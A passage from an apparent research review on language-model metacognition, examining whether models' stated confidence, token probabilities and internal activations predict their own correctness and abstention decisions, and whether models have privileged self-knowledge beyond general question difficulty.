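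Token probability was available in only seven combinations, and its gap was again close to zero. But it no longer predicted correctness clearly better than stated confidence, which did better in four of the seven. This fits the problem described earlier, that the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. To get less extreme probabilities on two of the question sets, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for an answer. This was too early for Gemini on SuperGPQA, where its token probability had an AUROC of about 0.52. Waiting until the end of the reasoning raised that only to 0.58.

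For these models, the study therefore gives little reason to ignore stated confidence in favour of token probability. It also gives weaker evidence for a separate decision component. Stated confidence typically kept 87% of its power to predict abstention after Kumaran controlled for both correctness and token probability, but controlling for token probability couldn't remove much because it contained little information about correctness. The models also saw their own reasoning in both later requests, so a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" could have both lowered the rating and encouraged the model to abstain.

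### What Gemma's activations predict

Kumaran recorded activations from the two Gemma models at the token just after the answer, before any request to commit or abstain. One probe used these activations to predict the later decision, and another used them to predict whether the answer was right.

In Gemma 4, the decision probe reached an AUROC of about 0.94 and the correctness probe about 0.66. The three confidence signals combined predicted correctness about as well as the correctness probe, but their AUROC for predicting the model's decision was about 0.12 lower than the decision probe's. So the activations contain a good deal of information about what the model will do that is missing from its ratings and token probabilities. The two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

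Comparing 0.94 for the decision with 0.66 for correctness understates how much information the model has about whether its answer is correct. The decision is the model's own output at temperature 0, after a prompt containing the same question and answer, so in principle the activations could determine it almost completely. Correctness depends on the world, and if the model has learned a wrong fact, its activations may contain no sign of the error for a probe to find.

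At the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, the decision probe scored only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore arises after the model has seen the options and its answer, though some is already present in the question.

Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's answers fell into two groups along the decision direction, and that the groups' sizes matched the shares of answers it later committed to and withheld. This could mean that the model had nearly decided before it was offered the choice, but some of the separation may come from fitting the probe to the same answers. The groups are 3.06 standard deviations apart, which for two bell-shaped groups would give an AUROC of about 0.98, higher than the probe's score on new questions.

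The causal evidence comes from steering the model's activations. Kumaran took the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, then removed the part that lay along the corresponding difference for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate. In Gemma 3, the two original directions overlapped too much (a cosine similarity of about 0.80) for Kumaran to separate them cleanly, so this result comes from only one model.

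### Self-assessment or readiness to commit?

Kumaran describes stated confidence as a partial readout of "commit-readiness", but accepts that it is still a kind of confidence and carries some information about correctness. When the consequences of a mistake change, readiness to commit can change while self-assessment stays the same. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is 80% likely should still say 80% when the treatment becomes more dangerous, even if she would no longer prescribe it. Similarly, when mistakes become more serious, a model's stated confidence should fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but not if it reflects self-assessed knowledge.

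The experiment didn't test whether a warning to be careful would have lowered the models' confidence ratings, because the requests for those ratings never mentioned abstaining. Kumaran did try a decision prompt without the warning, and the models abstained less often, but the gaps remained.

The simplest explanation for now is that the model forms some assessment of its answer that influences both its stated confidence and its decision whether to stand by the answer. This assessment would be only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. That would support the view that stated confidence tracks what the model believes it knows. High stated confidence would also be better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

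### Tests that don't need a stated number

A model could learn to make its stated confidence match its choices even if neither reflects its uncertainty, so it helps to know whether models also act on uncertainty when nobody asks for a confidence estimate.

An earlier study by Kumaran and four colleagues, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared decisions mainly with token probability. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and got 63.7% right. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and the usual warning to be careful. It abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. The token probability from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on. At a probability of 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain.

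The researchers compared this signal with what they call question difficulty, which they measured by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options shuffled and counting how often it was right. This count is close to actual knowledge as defined earlier. On its own, it explained much less about the abstentions than token probability did (a pseudo-R² of 0.019 compared with 0.106, where higher is better), and it added little once token probability was in the formula. GPT-4o's decisions therefore followed its confidence at the time more closely than what it could reliably answer, although both measures leave most of the variation unexplained.

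GPT-4o also wasn't good at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% when it could choose which ones to answer. If its answers had stayed the same between the rounds, it would have answered about 47% of the questions it could get right and 37% of those it couldn't.

Steering had a much larger effect here than in Kumaran's later study. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. But the researchers built the steering direction by contrasting cases in which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with cases in which the two were close. Adding the direction may therefore just make the model prefer the four answer options to the fifth option, abstaining. Their mediation analysis, which attributes 67% of the effect to a shift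 in confidence, has the same problem because it measures confidence partly by the probability of abstaining. So the direction controls whether the model abstains, but it may not represent what the model believes it knows.

Researchers can also avoid asking for a rating by giving the model a teammate. In the "Delegate Game" from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the team's score. The prompt includes an invented history of earlier questions that shows how good the teammate is. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should keep the questions it finds easy and pass on the rest. Ackerman ran the game with 17 models on factual and scientific questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

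Ackerman compared each model's decisions with how it had done on the same questions before the game, controlling for visible features of the question such as its length and topic. The correlation between answering a question and having got it right was never above 0.3, while the correlation between answering and how concentrated the model's token probabilities had been reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests the models were acting on something related to their own uncertainty, even though that uncertainty wasn't a very reliable guide to their mistakes. As with Kumaran's gap, part of the difference may arise because right or wrong is a cruder measure than a graded probability.

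Visible cues to difficulty often predicted the decisions as well as the models' own uncertainty did, or better. Some of these cues were misleading. Several models skipped factual questions that asked for a number, even though they did better than average on them. Such systematic misjudgement could explain why the remainder of stated confidence in Kumaran's study was sometimes higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

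Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 used delegation well enough to beat both its own solo score and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most models fell well short, partly because of how willing they were to delegate. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. The same general pattern appeared in a version with no teammate, where the model could pass instead. A low score in the game therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a reasonable self-assessment, because a preference for answering can hide one.

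### Predicting success at longer tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

They then offered each model nine contracts in a row for such tasks and showed it the results of those it had accepted. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. A model that maximizes its expected profit should therefore accept whenever its chance of success is above one half. Each model could solve half of its tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

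The models' decisions closely followed the probabilities they stated. For each model and each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off in stated probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly classified nearly all the decisions, which counts against the idea that models generally fail to act on what they report. The models also behaved as if they disliked risk, often declining contracts to which they gave better than even odds of success. Their main problem was that the probabilities they stated were too high.

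It is less convincing evidence that the reports reveal a hidden belief, because the model gave its decision right after its probability, in the same reply. It may write "YES" after "95%" only because that is the natural continuation. Kumaran's use of separate requests rules out this explanation. The cut-offs are also a lenient test, since the researchers chose them after seeing the decisions. A model that accepts every contract fits a low enough cut-off perfectly, even if its probabilities are meaningless.

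Over the nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. Failure had mainly made it more cautious, since its stated probabilities fell much less and remained too high, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its probabilities or its decisions. Claude's results suggest that readiness to commit and stated confidence aren't simply the same thing, because the first can fall without much change in the second. The experiment can't separate self-knowledge from a sense of which tasks are generally hard, though, because for most models the researchers drew the contracts from tasks that every tested model had solved or every one had failed.

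In a third experiment, ten models worked through 499 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified and updated their estimated chance of success after every action. These estimates did not reliably improve as the models became familiar with a problem. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after their first action. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

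### When models report doubt but don't act on it

In these experiments, the prompt offers the model an alternative to standing by its answer. Models may behave differently when they have to decide for themselves that an answer needs more work. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1 before solving a problem and again afterwards. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason for more or less time when their ratings were low.

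The length of an attempt is an imperfect measure of whether a model acts on doubt. Stopping early on a hopeless problem can be sensible, and a model may report low confidence precisely because a long attempt got nowhere. Better evidence comes from having an external program act on the scores. The researchers used 100 separate problems to fit a simple rule that decided from the two scores whether to accept an answer or request another attempt. A final step then chose among the attempts.

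This program raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 difficult problems from 48.3% to 56.9%. Combining four attempts at every problem reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost. The scores therefore contained useful information that the model did not ordinarily use. However, the rule had an advantage over the model because it was trained on problems with known answers, which showed how informative each score was.

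Cao and colleagues hid the scores from the step that chose the final answer, because scores for different attempts at the same problem were often similar and didn't reliably identify the best attempt. The scores were more useful for identifying problems that needed more work.

Wang (2026) makes a stronger claim in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of 16 models, that models fail to act on self-knowledge. One experiment gave them 597 tasks that each combined two subjects, and measured how often they attempted the parts from their weaker subjects and failed. The average failure rate was 60.0%. Showing the models their own earlier scores barely changed it (60.5%), and adding instructions on how to use the scores reduced it to 51.4%. When an external system used the scores to make decisions for the models, the rate fell to 14.3%.

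The last figure is less impressive than it appears, because passing a task on never counted as a failure. A system that passed every task on would have a failure rate of 0%. Of the tasks the actual system passed on, 38.7% were ones the model wouldn't have failed. Wang also treats the "MIRROR gap" as proof that every model is overconfident, since it is always positive. But the gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy in two answer formats, so it can't be negative and doesn't involve confidence. The paper's figures also conflict in places. The text gives 93.7% as the highest failure rate of any model, while the results table has one at 100%.

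Most of these problems don't undermine the comparison between the first two conditions, and it suggests that just telling a model which subjects it is weak in doesn't make it more careful. The comparison is little evidence of how the model assesses itself, because the scores came from the benchmark and described whole subjects. A model might reasonably attempt a question it finds easy in a subject where it usually does badly.

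Even when a prompt allows the model to abstain, its wording matters a great deal. In the final part of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the models had to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The paper reports that they could do this, but the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's small Qwen models showed the opposite mismatch, passing on over a quarter of the questions for which they had stated 90% confidence or more. When a model's decision doesn't match its stated confidence, it may therefore only have misunderstood the request for one or the other.

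### Answers that already admit ignorance

Sometimes a model withdraws its answer without being offered a choice by saying that it doesn't know. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers should keep such replies separate from confident mistakes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many wordings. They divided the questions that the models initially failed to answer correctly into those a model could answer correctly with another wording or setting, those on which it admitted doubt at least once, and those on which it was always wrong without any sign of doubt.

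When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of these questions fell into the last group. Adding an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" reduced this to 4%, while the group with admitted doubt grew from 2% to 32%. This is a lenient test, since a single admission under any wording was enough to move a question. Still, it shows that a plain, confident answer is weak evidence that a model has no doubts, because the model may only have followed an instruction to answer.

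Methods that look for uncertainty in the wording of a reply were best at flagging the questions with admitted doubt and worst at flagging the persistent confident errors. Kim and colleagues tested only two such methods, but the result is unsurprising, because these methods can't detect uncertainty in a reply that contains no hedging. Across all seven detectors based on some form of uncertainty, 31% of the replies in the doubt group went undetected when the models could say "I don't know", compared with 50% of the remaining confident errors.

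Counting "I don't know" replies as wrong answers can make stated confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, all at 90% confidence, and says "I don't know" to another 20 questions at 0%. If a researcher counts those 20 replies as wrong answers, the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. If the researcher leaves them out, it is 0.50, because the model gave every answer the same confidence. The higher score does reflect some self-knowledge about when to decline, but a user could learn as much by reading the replies.

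## Is the model judging its own knowledge, or only how hard the question looks?

Some questions are hard for every model, and a model could learn to state lower confidence on those without having any information about itself. Its stated confidence would still predict its errors fairly well. Researchers usually test for self-knowledge by having a second model predict the first model's errors. If the first model has information about itself that other models lack, which researchers call privileged access, it should predict its own errors better than the second model can. If it only recognizes hard questions, an equally capable second model should predict those errors just as well.

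### Predicting yourself and predicting someone else

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced this form of the test, applying it to a model's behaviour rather than the correctness of its answers. The researchers asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Without training on such questions, models did badly. The researchers then trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

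GPT-4o was the more capable model, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain its lower score. The advantage also held in the other direction, with GPT-4o scoring 49.4% when predicting its own behaviour and Llama scoring 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o's. But the models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Later studies of behaviour disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on a different prediction task and found no self-advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also found none after controlling for how similar the models were.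 In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both read the same record of its past behaviour.

Even firm evidence that models can predict their own behaviour wouldn't settle whether they can judge their own knowledge. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its reply by internally working out what it would say. A model could correctly predict that it would call Sydney the capital of Australia and still have no sign that this answer is wrong.

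Kadavath and colleagues had already tried a version of the test on correctness in 2022. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had been trained on different text, and then trained each to produce P(IK) on trivia. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model's average was therefore slightly higher, by about 0.06, on the questions that only it got right.

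That difference could come from the training, since each model had learned from its own record. So the researchers also trained both models on the same record, first A's and then B's. On A's record, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. On B's record, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. The researchers called the results mixed but encouraging.

### An outside model does about as well

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind, reached a more negative conclusion. The researchers trained models to predict whether a given model's answers to MMLU questions were right. When shown the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with 84.4% accuracy, while Llama3-70B predicted its own with 80.7%.

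The task is largely checking answers, so this result doesn't show that Llama lacks self-knowledge. Qwen knows more of the MMLU material, so it can often tell that Llama's answer is wrong. The same thing happened within the Gemma3 family, where Gemma3-4B judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time and the much larger Gemma3-27B judged them correctly 83.1% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the experiment without showing the answers. Qwen's lead in predicting Llama's correctness nearly vanished, with 78.2% accuracy to Llama's 77.6%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well as either model. We can therefore learn very little from accuracy here. The AUROCs were also close, at 0.753 for Qwen and 0.747 for Llama.

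A fairer comparison also has to allow for one model being the better predictor in general. Write $a_{XY}$ for the AUROC of model $X$ when it predicts the correctness of model $Y$. The average lead that two models have when predicting themselves is

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{AA}-a_{BA})+(a_{BB}-a_{AB})\bigr]$$

If A is simply better at predicting everyone, its extra skill raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. Applied to the published AUROCs, the formula gives these results:

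| Pair of models | Answer shown? | Average self-advantage (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Two 12B models (Kadavath and colleagues) | No | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | No | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | No | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | No | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | Yes | −0.017 |
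| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | Yes | −0.014 |

All four results without answers are positive, though any one of them could be noise. Xiao and colleagues tested on about 3,500 questions, and with that many, sampling error alone can move an AUROC by around 0.01. The negative results with answers make sense because a model that checks its own answer has the same gaps in its knowledge that produced the mistake, and an outside model may not share them.

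Xiao and colleagues are right that, for practical purposes, it hardly matters which model makes the prediction. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when they trained it only on its own record. Some of the gain probably comes from having about eight times as many examples. Still, other models' mistakes must be a good guide to Qwen's, or the extra examples wouldn't have helped.

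*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several cues that an outside predictor can use when it sees only the question. Guesses succeed more often on yes/no questions than on open ones. Some answer keys are incomplete, such as one that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a predictor can learn that correct answers to such questions get marked wrong. Topic is also a strong cue. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others.

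Seo and colleagues don't count a model's use of a question's topic as self-awareness. That seems a little strict, because "this model is weak at history" is a fact about the model and may not be true of another one. But anyone with the model's test results could learn it, which is why *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) compares it to third-person knowledge. Privileged access would have to include something the results don't reveal.

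### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like these hide privileged access because models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. Among Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If a probe could predict perfectly from Llama's activations whether Llama would be right, the same predictions would be correct for Qwen on about 80% of the factual questions, even though the probe had no information about Qwen.

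The researchers therefore trained probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other was wrong. Each probe read a model's activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. One probe used activations from the model whose correctness it was predicting, and others used activations from different models. A question's general difficulty is little help in predicting correctness here, since it can't easily explain why one model succeeded and the other failed.

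On the full set of questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over an outside predictor. On the disputed factual questions, they did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues report that they closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The advantage is smaller in AUROC itself. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outside predictor, it averaged 0.022 across layers and 0.046 at the best layer, with a maximum of 0.081.

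On mathematics, a model's own activations had no such advantage over outside activations. For the same three models on the MATH problems, the difference at the best layer was between −0.007 and +0.011. On GSM1K, a set of school math problems, the outside activations did better by 0.09 to 0.15, but the models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those questions.

The factual advantage was absent in the early layers. It became reliable at about layer 10 to 15, a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think this pattern reflects each model retrieving its own memories, because other research suggests that models recall facts in the middle layers. Mathematics may differ because a problem's structure makes it hard for every model. It may also differ because the probe reads the activations before the model starts writing its solution, so it can't detect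 mistakes the model makes along the way.

The test is somewhat biased towards finding an advantage. In the example above, the probe that reads Llama's activations is right about Qwen on 80% of all the factual questions but wrong on every disputed one, because Qwen always fails the disputed questions that Llama gets right. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the outside probe being misled. But Llama's activations could mislead it in this way only if they carried information about Llama's own success. The result is decent evidence that models hold some information about their own success, but the size of the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much.

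The signal is also weak in absolute terms. The published figures imply that on TriviaQA, the probe on Gemma's own activations averaged an AUROC of about 0.75 across all the questions and about 0.53 on the disputed ones. Most of the information the probe picked up therefore also predicts other models' success. Much of it came from the subject matter. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75% of their advantage over guessing.

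### Difficulty for others and difficulty for the model itself

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared how well probes on a model's activations predict a problem's difficulty for humans and the model's own success rate. On competition mathematics problems, probes on five model configurations predicted difficulty scores based on secondary school students' results with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The more GPT-OSS-20B reasoned, the harder its success rate was to predict.

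These numbers exaggerate the difference. The difficulty scores came from large numbers of students, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rate came from five attempts per problem, so it could take only six values and included random variation that a probe can't predict. The students' scores could also be predicted fairly well from the wording of the problems, since a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74.

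Still, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted which problems the model would fail better than the students' scores did. So the activations contain information beyond what is hard for people, about what is hard for language models in general or for this one in particular. We can't tell which of these it is from this experiment, because it didn't include another model's results on the same problems.

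In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's uncertainty predicted a problem's difficulty, defined as the share of other models that got it wrong. One measure of uncertainty was how often the model's answers disagreed across seven rewordings of a problem, including a Chinese translation. On two sets of competition problems, this measure had an average correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with difficulty. Semantic entropy did nearly as well, at about 0.51.

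The correlation for rewordings was still 0.42 to 0.55 when the researchers kept only the problems the model had solved. They conclude that these signals capture difficulty beyond the model's own correctness. But a single correct answer is a crude measure of what a model knows, because a problem it solves six times out of ten and one it solves every time can both be in the "solved" group. If the model answers the first problem inconsistently, that inconsistency reflects its own knowledge, and other models may fail the problem more often because they find it hard too.

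This makes the stated number harder to interpret. A model that accurately reported how consistent its own outputs are would also produce numbers that follow general difficulty, so a correlation with difficulty doesn't show that the model is judging only how hard the question looks. Visible cues to difficulty caused a similar problem in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

### One shared scale for 19 models

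The studies in the last two parts mostly measured signals that the models weren't asked to report. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, a report on the company's blog, asked 19 models whether they could correctly answer questions from SQuAD, a reading test, without the passages that contain the answers. Each model was told to explain its reasoning and then reply yes or no.

They compared the replies using tetrachoric correlation, a method from psychological testing. It assumes that a model gives each question a hidden continuous score and replies yes or no depending on which side of the model's own threshold the score falls on. For example, two models might give every question the same difficulty score from 0 to 10, but one replies yes to anything below 4 and the other to anything below 8. They would disagree about every question between 4 and 8, but the method is designed to detect that their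 hidden scores are identical.

One shared factor explained 55% of the variance in the hidden scores. A second factor explained another 30%, but scrambled data produced a similar one, so the researchers treat it as an artefact of the method. They found almost no relation between a model's average confidence and its average accuracy (slope 0.097, p = 0.5). They conclude that models share a rough sense of difficulty, learned from similar training text, and differ mainly in how cautious they are.

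The lack of a relation between the averages is good evidence that a model's overall yes rate is a poor guide to its ability. But the model could still be good at telling which questions it can answer. A very cautious model, for example, might say yes to only a tenth of the questions and still choose the tenth it knows best.

The shared factor is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learn from similar text may know the same things. If 19 students revise from a textbook that leaves out the French Revolution, they will all rightly doubt their answers about it. Their self-assessments would share a strong factor even if every student had honestly assessed their own knowledge. Removing the passages from SQuAD also leaves some questions that nobody could understand without them, and every model should reply no to those.

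Independent evidence suggests that models share gaps in their knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that this happened more with more accurate models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made numerical estimates. Their errors on individual questions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values counted for less. Errors in the answer key explained only a small part of this correlation.

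Pareto AI's researchers also tried to confirm the factor by steering a different model, Mistral-7B, towards yes or no. By adjusting the steering strength, they could match each of the 19 models' replies about 80% of the time. But two models that each reply yes to 90% of questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, so this figure means little unless we know how often the models replied yes. The steering strength tracked the models' thresholds closely, which is unsurprising because the researchers calculated the thresholds from how often each model replied yes.

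The company's researchers later addressed the objection about shared knowledge in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), which extended the study to 20 models and six sets of questions. On SQuAD, one factor explained about 68% of the variance in which questions the models got right. Accuracy was therefore at least as one-dimensional as confidence, as the objection predicts, so a shared factor in confidence is not by itself evidence against self-knowledge.

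Their better argument is that the confidence factor and the accuracy factor don't match well. Questions' positions on the two factors had a correlation of 0.59, which fell to 0.23 when they kept only the questions on which the models substantially disagreed in both confidence and accuracy. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both scores, which usually lowers a correlation. But 0.23 is low enough to suggest that the models' shared sense of difficulty is poor on the questions where self-knowledge would be most useful.

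Moran and Whiting also compared models directly. When one model replies yes to a question and another replies no, the first should be more likely to get it right if their replies reflect self-knowledge. On SQuAD, the association was tiny, at 0.037 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it disappeared among pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. This test has little power for any one pair. If two models differ in their replies on 20% of 1,000 questions and, independently, in correctness on 20%, only about 40 questions will differ in both ways and be usable for the test. But 20 models give up to 190 pairs, so a large effect should have shown up.

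In six of seven further comparisons, the average reply of all the models predicted a particular model's correctness better than 20 repeated replies from that model did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 using the average of all the models and 0.622 using Haiku's own replies. This doesn't prove that Haiku's replies contained no information specific to Haiku, because an average over many models is less noisy than one model's replies.

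These results are compatible with those of Ashuach and colleagues, because a model's activations can contain a faint signal about its own memory that its yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect, especially when that answer is a single word. The two studies used different models and questions, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

Mathematics was an apparent exception in Moran and Whiting's data. Differences in confidence predicted which model would succeed, even among models of similar accuracy, but the effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model has to use the ability in order to learn whether it has it. For a user, however, confidence based on a real attempt is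 at least specific to the model and the problem.

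## What happens to confidence when the model's knowledge, or its picture of itself, is changed?

Questions differ in many ways at once, so when a model states a lower probability for one question than for another, it may lack the answer, or the question may just look hard. An experiment that changes only one thing gives stronger evidence than a comparison across questions. If researchers teach a model the answer to a question, the wording and the question's difficulty for other models stay the same, so the model's stated probability should rise if it tracks the model's own knowledge but not if it tracks general difficulty. If they tell the model to play an expert, its knowledge stays the same, so a probability that tracks knowledge shouldn't change.

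Few interventions change only one thing. Extra training can change how a model handles yes-or-no questions as well as what it knows, and text added to a prompt can affect confidence through its topic and length as well as the information it contains. The most useful experiments therefore measure both accuracy and confidence before and after the change.

### Adding information to the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to produce P(IK) from questions alone, then put relevant text before the questions. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. P(IK) therefore depends on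 more than the difficulty of the question itself.

Kadavath and colleagues also added hints to school mathematics problems. P(IK) generally rose as the hint included more of a worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced a lower P(IK) than good hints, though they still partly fooled the model. Hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK). They consider all these responses appropriate, but an irrelevant hint doesn't remove the model's ability to solve the problem, so the drop is appropriate only if the hint also distracts the model enough to lower its accuracy.

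Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* and also measured accuracy. They asked Qwen2.5-7B "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They had trained the model to produce this answerability score, which is similar to P(IK). They put short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, excluding any text that contained the correct answer.

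| Text before the question | Average answerability score (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 40.8 |
| Related words | 67.4 | 47.8 |
| Related sentences, correct | 67.7 | 51.0 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 77.2 | 39.7 |
| Unrelated words | 18.4 | 42.4 |
| Unrelated sentences | 29.8 | 43.6 |

The score mainly followed whether the text was on topic. Correct related text raised the score about as much as it raised accuracy, which is consistent with good tracking. But false sentences on the right topic also raised the score, by 17 points, while accuracy fell slightly, and unrelated words cut the score by more than 40 points while accuracy rose slightly. Topic could also explain some of the rise from 18% to 78% in the rodeo example, since the article is about exactly the right subject. It is a less likely explanation for the difference between good and bad hints, because both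 concern the problem at hand.

Fu and colleagues started from the psychologist Asher Koriat's proposal that people judge whether they know something partly by how much comes to mind. Evidence from medicine fits this proposal fairly well. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) varied the evidence in medical cases. The model's confidence was highest when the evidence was strong and clear, lower when it was moderate, and lower still when information was missing, but it did not respond properly to contradictory evidence. After the researchers controlled for the strength and quality of the evidence, confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, though there were few wrong answers to compare.

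A model's own working can also help it judge whether it will succeed. On 440 competition mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues' answerability score had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model had only the question, 0.74 when it also had three quarters of its own solution, and 0.91 when it had the whole solution.

### Teaching a model new facts

Text in a prompt changes the information available to a model for one reply, whereas further training changes the knowledge stored in the model. Fu and colleagues trained seven models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions and answers. Accuracy rose by 2 to 12 points in all seven, but the AUROC of the answerability score fell in six.

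That headline overstates the result a little. Only Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell by a large amount, from 0.739 to 0.519. The two smallest models were already close to guessing, and the AUROCs of the other four changed by 0.042 or less, which could be noise. In a separate set of runs, though, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC also fell substantially, from 0.735 to 0.592.

A gentler form of training gives a cleaner test. The researchers sampled Qwen2.5-7B's own replies to 5,000 trivia questions, replaced any wrong answer with the right one, and trained the model only on the answer itself. This taught it the new facts without harming its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The published error rates also show how often the model judged that it could answer, meaning that its score was above 0.5. After the training, it said "yes" to 68.1% of the questions it got right and 58.9% of those it got wrong, so the overall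 share was

$$0.966\times0.681+0.034\times0.589=0.68$$

The same calculation gives the other figures in the last two columns:

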